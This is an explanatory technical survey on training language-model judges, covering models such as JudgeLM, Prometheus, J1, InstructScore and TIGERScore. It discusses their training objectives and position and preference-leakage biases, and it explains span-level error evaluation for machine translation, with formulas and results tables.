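> Rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail of both answers. Give each an overall score from 1 to 10. Write only the two scores on the first line, then explain them. Do not let the order of the answers affect your judgement.
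>
> Target output
>
> 3 8
>
> Answer 1 says that the bridge will close for six weeks, but the article says six months. Answer 2 gives the correct length, date and reason. It leaves out the cost and the bus route.

During training, the model reads the input $x$ and predicts the target $y$ one token at a time. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it:

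$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the model gives the first score, "3", a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. The explanation has many more tokens than the scores, so it can easily account for most of the loss.

### JudgeLM

Zhu and colleagues sampled 105,000 instructions from four public collections and gathered answers from 11 open models. For each instruction they picked two answers at random, and GPT-4 scored them and explained its scores, once with a reference answer and once without. They used 100,000 of the instructions for training and kept 5,000 for testing. GPT-4's judgements for the training set cost about $4,000. The judges are versions of Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters.

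In one example from the JudgeLM paper, the question is how many albums a band with two albums would have after making two more. The first answer is just "4" and the second is an unfinished sentence containing the band's name. ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore all score the unfinished sentence higher, while JudgeLM gives the first answer a 10 and the second a 1.

The table shows how model size and the amount of data affected the results. *Agreement* is the share of test pairs on which the judge and GPT-4 reached the same verdict (first answer better, second better or a tie). *Consistency* is the share on which the judge's verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

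| Parameters | Agreement, 3,500 examples | Agreement, 100,000 examples | Consistency, 3,500 examples | Consistency, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 75.9% | 83.7% | 73.5% | 82.6% |
| 13 billion | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| 33 billion | 85.4% | 90.1% | 85.2% | 87.9% |

The largest model did better with 3,500 examples than the smallest did with 100,000, so a bigger model can help more than a bigger dataset.

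JudgeLM writes its scores before its reasons, so an evaluator can stop it after the first line. On eight A100 graphics processors, the 7B model judged the 5,000 test pairs in 3 minutes without reasons and 50 minutes with them. The 33B model took 15 minutes without reasons. The two headline results, over 90% agreement and a time of 3 minutes, come from different models.

### Position, knowledge and format bias

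Zhu and colleagues name three biases in fine-tuned judges and change the training data to reduce each one.

To reduce *position bias*, the developer uses *swap augmentation*, adding training examples with the two answers in the opposite order. The target changes to match, so "3 8" becomes "8 3" and the explanation refers to the answers by their new numbers.

*Knowledge bias* refers to errors that arise when the judge lacks the facts it needs or has learned wrong ones. In one example, a judge scored two answers to a task that involved sorting technology firms into cloud-software and semiconductor companies. It gave 8 to an answer that called Intel and AMD cloud-software companies and 2 to a mostly correct one. *Reference support* adds a reference answer to the training input, along with scores that GPT-4 gave after seeing that reference. A judge trained this way gave the first answer 3 and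 the mostly correct one 8.

*Format bias* appears when a judge is trained without references but given one in use, or trained with references but used without one. *Reference drop* removes the reference from a random part of the training examples, so that one judge learns to work with or without it.

Zhu and colleagues tested these changes on the 7B model with 3,500 training examples. The last column gives the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the answers revealed a bias towards the one shown first.

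| Training | References in the test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% |
| No references, swap augmentation | No | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% |
| References | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% | 11.6% |
| No references | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% | 29.4% |
| References | No | 75.7% | 73.4% | 20.9% |
| Reference drop | No | 76.9% | 77.1% | 17.3% |
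| Reference drop | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% | 11.5% |

Swap augmentation improved consistency by more than 5 points but barely changed agreement. Format bias was clear only when a judge trained without references was given them, which made it perform much worse. A judge trained with references but tested without them performed almost as well as a judge trained without any. The gain from reference support is harder to interpret because GPT-4 changed most of its scores when given a reference, so the judges with and without references probably had different target labels.

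Having the judge write its explanation first did not help much either. Its bias towards the first answer fell from 19.8% to 15.1%, but its bias towards the second rose from 6.7% to 10.6%, so the bias was split more evenly between the two positions while the verdicts were hardly more consistent.

### Why agreement with a teacher is not agreement with people

Zhu and colleagues compare JudgeLM's 90% agreement with its teacher, GPT-4, to the 82% agreement among people on MT-Bench. But a student can match its teacher by repeating the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher agrees with people on 80% of pairs and a student agrees with the teacher on 90%. If there are only two possible verdicts, the student could agree with people on as few as 70% of pairs, if it differs from the teacher only where the teacher was right, or as many as 90%, if it differs only where the teacher was wrong.

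GPT-4 was also inconsistent, changing its verdict on 14% of the test pairs when the answers swapped places. Measuring agreement with GPT-4 gives a judge full credit for copying these verdicts. This may explain why combining all three changes to the training data lowered the 33B model's agreement with GPT-4 from 90.1% to 89.0%, even though it raised consistency from 87.9% to 91.4%.

On a separate test set labelled by people, the 33B model agreed with the human labels on 75.2% of pairs, the 13B model on 69.0% and the 7B model on 65.1%. GPT-4 had scored 66.5% in an earlier study, perhaps with a different prompt. Some of the drop from 89% to 75% may have occurred because about half the questions were of types missing from JudgeLM's test set. On JudgeLM's own questions, the 33B model agreed with one human annotator on 90.7% of pairs, compared with 84.5% for GPT-4 and 79.8% for a second person.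 But the paper's authors did this annotation themselves, and labels from one person are a limited standard for comparison.

### PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus

Other early judges differed in what the model sees and what it produces. PandaLM, from 2023, learned from GPT-3.5's labels to compare two answers. Auto-J, from the same year, learned from only a few thousand judgements by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote these judgements using detailed criteria for the type of task, such as writing an email or solving a maths problem. Auto-J did not see the criteria and had to learn them from the judgements.

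Every training example for Prometheus includes a rubric and a reference answer, so that users can later supply a new rubric. Prometheus 2, from 2024, also compares answers. Its parameters are the average of those from two copies of a model, one trained to score answers and the other to compare them.

| Judge | Source of labels | Training data | Criteria | Output | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
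| PandaLM | GPT-3.5 | 300,000 comparisons | Implied | Preference with reasons | Not needed |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 100,000 pairs | Four fixed qualities | Two scores from 1 to 10, which give a preference | Optional |
| Auto-J | GPT-4 | About 3,400 comparisons and 1,000 single ratings | Implied | Preference, or a critique and a score from 1 to 10 | Not needed |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 100,000 rated responses | Rubric given | Feedback, then a score from 1 to 5 | Needed |
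| Prometheus 2 | GPT-4 | 100,000 rated responses and 200,000 comparisons | Rubric given | Feedback, then a score or a preference | Part of the training format |

Someone who wants to check summaries only for consistency would find Prometheus's format more suitable, because JudgeLM's overall score also rewards detail and helpfulness. (InstructScore, another judge of this period, lists individual errors instead.)

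More data does not always make a better judge. With the same 7B starting model, Zhu and colleagues got 71.3% agreement with GPT-4 by training on 3,500 of their own JudgeLM examples, and 68.6% by training on PandaLM's 300,000. The test favoured the JudgeLM data because its examples were built the same way, and the judge trained on PandaLM's data was more consistent. A model may need few examples if it can already do much of the task. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that a 4B model with no judge training could predict GPT-5.4's ratings of the 4B model's own answers well above chance. Training on 160 examples made the predictions more accurate. Rating one's own answers is a different task from judging other models' answers, though.

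### Learning from good and bad judgements

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the judge only judgements to imitate. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also shows it judgements to avoid. The developer takes a pair of answers for which the better one is known and has a model judge it several times. A judgement $y^+$ that reaches the right verdict is good, and a judgement $y^-$ that reaches the wrong one is bad. Training then minimises

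$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and $\beta$ controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls as the good judgement becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

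In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) apply a similar contrast to the verdict alone. Their data comes from public collections of judgements and preferences, model answers to knowledge tests such as MMLU, and pairs of chat answers in contrasting styles. Where a human label or correct answer was available, they had Qwen2.5-72B write judgements and kept only those that reached the right verdict. They also updated older judgements by models such as ChatGPT. Each new judgement covers the user's request, the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, and the reasoning, then gives a verdict.

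The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Because they keep only judgements that earn a reward of 1, the training reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the reasoning plus a special loss at the verdict token:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log p(\text{right verdict}) + \log p(\text{wrong verdict})\big)$$

If the margin $\gamma$ is 1 and the model gives the right verdict a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, the loss is 0.59. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is zero. This loss keeps the many reasoning tokens before the verdict from outweighing it in training.

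Their 7B judge got 63.1% on JudgeBench, a test of whether judges can pick the correct answer to hard questions, while the model it started from got 23.2%. On JudgerBenchV2, their own test of broader preferences, the score rose only from 57.1% to 60.5%. JudgeBench draws partly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the judge's training may have suited that test particularly well.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

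In full reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgements during training and receives a reward for each. Most of the recent judges use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model judges the same input $G$ times, and the training compares each reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes every token of a judgement more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Only the verdict or score needs a known answer, so no one has to write an example explanation.

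Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained 3B and 7B judges in this way on JudgeLM's data, with GPT-4's scores as the known answers. Their reward has four parts:

- *Format*: 1 for the correct layout, −0.5 for scores outside the scale and −1 for severe errors.
- *Order*: 2 if the scores put the answers in the right order and −1.5 if not.
- *Distance*: 1 if both scores are exactly right, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
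- *Confidence*: 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as GPT-4's.

Suppose the judge rates the two Harwick answers above four times, always in the correct layout. The known scores are 3 and 8.

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Distance | Confidence | Reward | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| 3, 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.54 |
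| 3, 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.43 |
| 6, 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.72 |

Training mainly pushes the model away from the fourth judgement, which prefers the false summary.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on the same data in the ordinary way, so their results compare ordinary fine-tuning directly with reinforcement learning. The 3B models agreed with GPT-4 almost equally often, at 83.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 83.7% with reinforcement learning. But their agreement with PandaLM's human labels was 70.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.7% with reinforcement learning. For the 7B models, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points of agreement with GPT-4 and 4.7 points with people. Imitating GPT-4's judgements word for word may teach a judge patterns that help it predict GPT-4 but not people. Chen and colleagues instead emphasise reasoning, because the gains were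 larger for types of question that need more of it, but they compared only five types.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided human labels by creating pairs in which one answer was likely to be worse. For 17,000 chat prompts, a model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and that response served as the worse answer to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse answer had the wrong result. The judge received a reward of 1 for picking the better answer. In a stricter version, it received the reward only if it picked that answer both times when the pair was shown in both orders.

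An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained with DPO on the same 22,000 pairs. On JudgeBench, the 8B EvalPlanner got 30.2% and the 8B J1 got 42.0%, counting a pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. At 70B, EvalPlanner got 56.6% and J1 got 60.0%. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8B J1 on each pair in only one order, it got 36.6%. The stricter reward raised it to 45.4%.

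They also trained a judge to score one answer at a time, with a reward of 1 if the better answer of a pair got the higher score. The 8B version got 57.7% on JudgeBench and the pairwise judge got 45.4%, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The pairwise judge had to be right in both orders, which guessing would achieve only 25% of the time, while random scores would order nearly half the pairs correctly. If we average the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders and count the scoring judge's ties as half right, the pairwise judge gets 58.5% at 8B and the scoring judge gets 61.7%. At 70B they get 70.8% and 68.3%, so neither approach is clearly better.

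### Judges that run code, and rewards for good reasons

A judge that reasons only in words can fail at simple counting. One test prompt asks for a letter in capitals with at least 40 uses of "O". Qwen3-8B counted 23 in one answer and 20 in the other, then stated that the second had more. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model to write and run Python, which found 58 and 60 and showed that the second answer was not all in capitals. The reward is

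$$R = R_c \times \big(0.1 + 0.9\,[\text{format and code use both correct}]\big)$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 or 0. A right verdict with faulty code therefore earns 0.1. For safety and general chat, the full reward requires the judge not to run any code. The data is about 26,000 pairs, some with human preferences and some with answers that a program can check.

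Without training, access to code lowered Qwen3-8B's JudgeBench score from 67.5% to 65.9%. The trained judge, TIR-Judge-Zero, scored 72.0%. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the one good answer from several, TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4%, compared with 76.5% for Claude Opus 4. It did better than Claude on maths (84.1% against 74.9%) but much worse on factual accuracy (64.8% against 82.7%), which running code does little to check.

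Rewarding only the verdict can also reward a judge that is right for a bad reason. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution but says both are factually correct, although a human reviewer had found errors in the worse one. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare judges' critiques with human ones. Even strong models often reached the right verdict with a critique that did not match the human one. This happened in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques may have made valid points that the human reviewer left out.

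Their reward is −1 for a malformed answer, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, with a bonus if the main points of the critique overlap enough with those of a human critique. Because few datasets contain human critiques, a second model learns to predict the bonus for the rest of the 164,000 training pairs. On RewardBench 2, the bonus raised the 7B judge from 54.4% to 57.6%. Across seven benchmarks, the average rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

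The table compares judges with the models they started from.

| Judge | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2, 7B | JudgeBench | 23.2% | 63.1% |
| CompassJudger-2, 32B | JudgeBench | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| J1, 8B | JudgeBench, both orders | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| J1, 70B | JudgeBench, both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 4B | JudgeBench | 63.9% | 73.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | JudgeBench | 67.5% | 72.0% |
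| Wang and colleagues, 7B | RewardBench 2 | 30.5% | 57.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 32B | RewardBench 2 | 61.5% | 78.7% |

The gains can be compared only roughly because the papers run the tests differently. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gets 68.9% on JudgeBench in one paper and 73.1% in another. Reasoning before the verdict isn't always necessary. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an 8B Skywork model that outputs only a number got 79.1% on RewardBench 2, slightly more than their 32B judge.

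### What a judge inherits from its teacher

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a student judge can pick up its teacher's preference for long answers or for answers in a certain position. Swapping the order of the answers in the training data counters position bias, but most biases have no such simple fix. Imitating a teacher can also reduce bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) compared judges that first imitated different teachers' reasoning and then went through identical reinforcement learning. All were less biased than a judge trained without a teacher's reasoning, and the one that had imitated GPT-4o was the least biased.

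A judge can be trained without a teacher model when the correct verdicts are known. Xu and colleagues also trained a second version of their judge, which began by learning to imitate 10,000 judgements from Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8B parameters, this version scored 72.6% on JudgeBench and 71.6% on RewardBench 2, about the same as the version trained without a teacher (72.0% and 73.4%).

When an evaluator uses several judges that learned from the same model, such as GPT-4, their agreement may only reflect that shared training. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes evidence that student models keep detectable traces of the models that taught them.

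A judge can also give inflated scores to a system whose training data came from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for this bias, and counts two models as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if they belong to the same family. JudgeLM could show this bias towards any chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers, because JudgeLM itself learned from GPT-4.

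To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against each other. If $W(i,j)$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right], \qquad \bar{W}_i=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}$$

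and $\bar{W}_j$ is the same average for the student of $j$. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the average was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The score can't show which judge is wrong. A student may simply have learned the qualities that its teacher values, and two reasonable judges may value different qualities. But the choice of judge can clearly decide which student wins.

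The effect was weaker when the judge and the data's source were less closely related. For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related versions of the two models judged the students, and to 2.8% when older generations did. It was also lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the teachers' preferences through DPO instead of from their answers. When Li and colleagues made the data's source a descendant of the judge, the score was 19% to 22%. Their main experiments used only prompted judges and did not test a judge descended from the data's source. The size of the effect for a fine-tuned judge such as JudgeLM is therefore uncertain.

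Zhu and colleagues checked whether JudgeLM favours GPT-4's own answers. JudgeLM preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's in 59% of comparisons and GPT-3.5's in 16%. In a sample of 500 of GPT-4's wins, they found GPT-4's answer was better in 482. This is weak evidence against bias, since GPT-4 was much stronger than GPT-3.5 and they examined only GPT-4's wins.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their style but keep their content, which cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge to identify the author is not a useful check. Rewriting did not help in a second test, which used human-labelled pairs where one answer came from a model trained on GPT data. GPT-4's errors in favour of that model exceeded its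 errors against it by 17.8 points before rewriting and 18.7 after. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Leakage can also affect developers' tests of a new judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations, on 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. The probe and a prompted 8B judge were then each used to provide rewards for training another model. The probe took 2.3 hours to judge responses, compared with 25 hours for the prompted judge, and the model trained with it scored higher (0.643 against 0.594). But GPT-4o also gave those scores, so part of the probe's advantage may come from having learned GPT-4o's preferences.

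## Training a judge to list and explain errors

A developer can't tell from a score of 2 for summary C what to fix. Some of the trained judges above also write an explanation, but they produce the score separately, so the explanation may not match it. A judge can instead list the errors in the text, and a fixed formula can turn the list into a score. The score then always matches the list, though the list can be wrong.

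Professional translators already work this way. Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a translator marks the words that contain each error, names its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels its severity. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained a judge to produce such lists for several kinds of text, with an explanation of each error. Their judge, InstructScore, takes off 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. If a summary of the Harwick article should also mention the cost and the buses, the list for summary C might look like this:

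| Place | Type | Severity | Explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "six weeks" | Wrong fact | Major | The article says six months | −5 |
| "£1.2 million" (in the article) | Omission | Minor | The summary leaves out the cost | −1 |
| "Station Road" (in the article) | Omission | Minor | The summary leaves out the bus diversion | −1 |

The total for Summary C is −7. Summary A makes the same two omissions but gives the correct length of the closure, so it would get −2. Someone who cares only about consistency can ignore the omissions, which leaves −5 for C and 0 for A.

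The weights are a convention. With these weights, five clumsy phrases count as much as a false closing time. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, converts error lists to scores by starting from 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. C would get 85, and four minor errors would count as much as a major one. A plain sum also penalises length, because longer texts have room for more errors.

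### How InstructScore learns to report errors

Lists of errors by professional translators are expensive, and for most other tasks there are hardly any. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 create the training data, in five steps:

1. *Write texts with known errors.* GPT-4 wrote 10,000 sentences on different topics. For each one, the researchers picked between one and five errors at random, with a type and severity for each. GPT-4 wrote a version containing those errors and gave the place and an explanation of each. It also reworded the original sentence to serve as a reference, so that the judge would not learn to treat every difference in wording as an error.
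2. *Train the judge.* A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters learned to read the reference and the faulty text and write the list of errors.
3. *Run it on real output.* The judge read 2,000 machine translations from Chinese into English and wrote eight different reports on each.
4. *Check the reports.* GPT-4 looked for ten kinds of failure in these 16,000 reports.
5. *Train again.* The researchers fine-tuned the judge on the 4,777 reports that came out best.

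The synthetic data contains unintended mistakes. In the paper's example, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a grammar error. It wrote "making the reader bored with too many details", which is grammatical, and explained that the phrase changes the meaning.

Such a mismatch is one of the ten failures that GPT-4 checks for in step 4. Each error in a report has four fields (type, location, severity and explanation), and a failure affects either one field or all four.

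| Failure | Field spoiled |
|---|---|
| The type does not match the explanation | Type |
| The place does not match the explanation | Place |
| The words given as the place are not in the text | Place |
| The severity is wrong | Severity |
| The explanation refers to words that are not in the text | Explanation |
| There is an error at that place, but the explanation is wrong | Explanation |
| The supposed error is not an error | All four |
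| The report has already listed this error | All four |
| The report pairs a wrong phrase with the wrong correction | All four |
| One entry covers several errors | All four |

A report's mark is the share of its fields that are correct. Suppose a report on summary C lists three errors with four fields each, or 12 fields in all. If it mislabels "six weeks" as a grammar error, one field is wrong. If one of the other listed errors is "two rusty supports", which is actually correct in the summary, all four fields for that entry are wrong too, and the mark is 7/12.

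Xu and colleagues compared the final scores with human ratings on several tasks. The table gives Kendall correlations, multiplied by 100. COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 are metrics trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Learned from human ratings | Chinese–English translation | Text written from data | Image captions | Dialogue from keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Yes | 42.8 | – | – | – |
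| BLEURT-20 | Yes | 36.1 | 40.2 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| InstructScore | No | 40.3 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4, prompted for a score | No | 38.2 | – | – | – |
| BERTScore | No | 31.6 | 32.8 | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| BLEU | No | 14.5 | 20.1 | 13.8 | 10.9 |

InstructScore did better than BLEURT-20 on three of the four tasks, including the dialogue task, which its training data did not cover. On a fifth task, writing a sentence that uses given words, it ranked outputs as people did 58.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% for BLEURT-20. It was weaker on translations into German, where a prompted GPT-3.5 did better. InstructScore is built on LLaMA, which had learned mostly from English text.

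### Dropping the reference

InstructScore needs a reference for every text. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 models to find errors without one. The 42,484 training examples cover six kinds of task, from summarisation to maths problems. GPT-4 wrote the error lists with access to the references, and the researchers then discarded any list that relied on a reference to justify an error. TIGERScore gives each error its own penalty, from −0.5 to −5.

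Over seven tasks, the 13-billion-parameter version of TIGERScore had an average Kendall correlation of 33.7, compared with 36.4 for a prompted GPT-4 and 18.7 for InstructScore. InstructScore's average is low partly because some tasks, such as maths problems (−3.9), were far from its training, but it scored higher than TIGERScore on translation (40.4 against 36.5). The "human" ratings for some tasks, including long answers to questions, came from GPT-4, TIGERScore's teacher model, so TIGERScore's average partly measures agreement with that model.

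Neither judge lets the user define a criterion. For *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) dropped the error list and trained an 8B model to write an analysis and a rating for whatever criterion the user describes. They started with about 500,000 texts that people had rated, from 58 datasets, and had GPT-4 evaluate each text ten times. They preferred texts on which GPT-4's ratings were consistent and close to the human rating, which left about 67,000 training examples. In a second stage, they trained the model with a version of DPO, using GPT-4's most frequent rating as the good answer and its other ratings as bad ones.

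Themis had an average Spearman correlation of 0.542 with human ratings over six tasks, compared with 0.521 for GPT-4 and 0.319 for TIGERScore. GPT-4 did better on dialogue and translation. The comparison puts TIGERScore at a disadvantage because its single overall score was used for every criterion. Themis also confused criteria less than GPT-4 did. When the researchers damaged texts in one respect, Themis lowered its ratings of the unaffected criteria by an average of 0.79 points, and GPT-4 by 0.98. This test alone can't show that a judge is good, since a judge that never changed its ratings would get a perfect result.

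A language model can also list errors without being trained as a judge. In *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of MQM error types, definitions of three severities and three worked examples. They used the same examples for every language, so the prompt works for any language pair. In WMT's 2023 competition, GEMBA-MQM ordered 96.5% of pairs of translation systems as people did, the best result of any metric.

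### Right scores with wrong explanations

A judge can produce good scores from bad error lists, even though a list looks more trustworthy than a bare number. The clearest evidence comes from InstructScore's second round of training. Three people checked its reports on 100 translations before and after that round. The share of correct fields rose from 77.3% to 87.9%, and failures that spoil all four fields became less than half as common. Yet the scores' Kendall correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.404 to 0.403.

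The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the three checkers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.39). One saw a gain of 3 points and another a gain of 19. The scores could stay the same despite an improvement because they depend only on how many errors the judge lists and the severity it assigns them, so a wrong type, place or explanation has no effect.

Kocmi and Federmann found the same problem in an earlier version of their prompt, which included a category for "locale convention", meaning local formats for things such as dates and currencies. With GPT-3.5, this category made up 32% of the errors marked in 15 languages. For example, the model marked the word "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a ticket price. When they removed the category, the model marked 15% fewer errors overall, but its accuracy at ranking systems only fell from 78.6% to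 78.4%. Spurious errors do little harm to a ranking if they are spread evenly over the systems, but they matter much more to a developer who is trying to fix the translations.

For TIGERScore, human experts read 350 error lists, 50 from each task. They found fault with the explanations of 164 of the 459 errors, or 36%, and marked down 103 of the lists for overlooking errors. They gave 70.8% of the lists at least 3 out of 5 for overall quality, a figure that the paper's abstract presents as the accuracy of the explanations. Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 check a smaller sample, and it found 89% of the lists free of invented or false claims. The two results aren't directly comparable because the samples and questions were different, but GPT-4 may well be lenient when checking a judge trained on its output.

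Jiang and colleagues tested how often TIGERScore reports false errors by running it on the references, which should have none. The 13B version found no errors in 94.5% of the reference answers to long questions, but in only 48% of the reference summaries and 21% of the reference translations. Most of the penalties were small, and some of the errors may have been real, because references are often imperfect, as the expert ratings of news summaries showed. WMT (2026) added a separate task in which the judge only has to recognise passages without errors.

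Gao and colleagues point out that someone has to evaluate a judge's explanations separately from its scores. A list of errors makes this easier because, unlike a score of 2, it gives readers details they can check. They can compare "six weeks" with the article in a few seconds.

### Finding the right place

Testing whether a judge marks the right words is harder than comparing scores. The usual measures are *precision*, the share of the judge's marks that are correct, *recall*, the share of the real errors that it marks, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. All three depend on what counts as a match. Suppose people mark "six weeks" in summary C and the judge marks "close for six weeks". If only exact matches count, the judge gets no credit. If any overlap counts, it gets full credit, but so would a judge that marked the whole sentence.

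Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, recommend partial credit. They pair each of the judge's marks $\hat{s}$ with at most one human mark $s$, and count the characters that the two share:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{S}|}\sum_{(\hat{s},s)\in M}\frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|\hat{s}|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\hat{s},s)\in M}\frac{|\hat{s}\cap s|}{|s|}$$

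$\hat{S}$ is the set of the judge's marks, $S$ is the set of human marks and $M$ is the set of pairs. In the example, the judge marked 19 characters and 9 of them were right, so its precision is 0.47. Its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.64.

They also recommend pooling the errors from all texts before averaging. Many translations have no errors, and a judge that marks nothing gets a perfect F1 on each of those. Averaging F1 over texts therefore rewards judges that mark few errors. One entry in WMT's 2025 competition, with a recall of 6%, came first of 13 when Perrella and colleagues averaged over texts and last when they pooled the errors. WMT adopted the pooled measure for 2026, with a minor error counting a quarter as much as a major one.

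Perrella and colleagues used this measure to compare prompted models with people on four sets of translations that three groups of translators had marked independently. One group's marks served as the answer key. The table gives F1 multiplied by 100.

| Translations | First human group | Second human group | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
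| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

People clearly did better than the best model on German and about as well on the other two sets. On the same data, automatic metrics match or beat people when the test compares only scores. Perrella and colleagues suggest that mistakes about where the errors are cancel out in a score. If a judge misses "six weeks" but wrongly marks "two rusty supports" as a major error, summary C still gets −7. The human figures are low too, so even professional translators often disagree about where the errors are.

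This disagreement also limits what a judge can learn from human marks. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on the MQM marks that translators had made for WMT since 2020. Their judge, GemSpanEval, quotes each error and gives its type and severity, but does not explain it. A short quotation can be ambiguous, so GemSpanEval adds neighbouring words until the quotation is unique. In one set of German translations, 21% of the marked passages occurred more than once in the text.

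On WMT's 2024 translations, GemSpanEval had an average F1 of 20.3, about the same as the 20.5 of xCOMET-XXL, an earlier trained model that labels each token as correct or wrong. On translations from Japanese into Chinese, Gemma 3 without fine-tuning scored higher than GemSpanEval (28.4 against 25.3). Juraska and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people mark errors across years and languages. Even a version trained on the human marks for those same translations reached only 37.1. At WMT25, GemSpanEval came second on Perrella and colleagues' measure with 20.6, behind a prompted Qwen3 with 22.4. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) lists accurate error detection among the persistent challenges.

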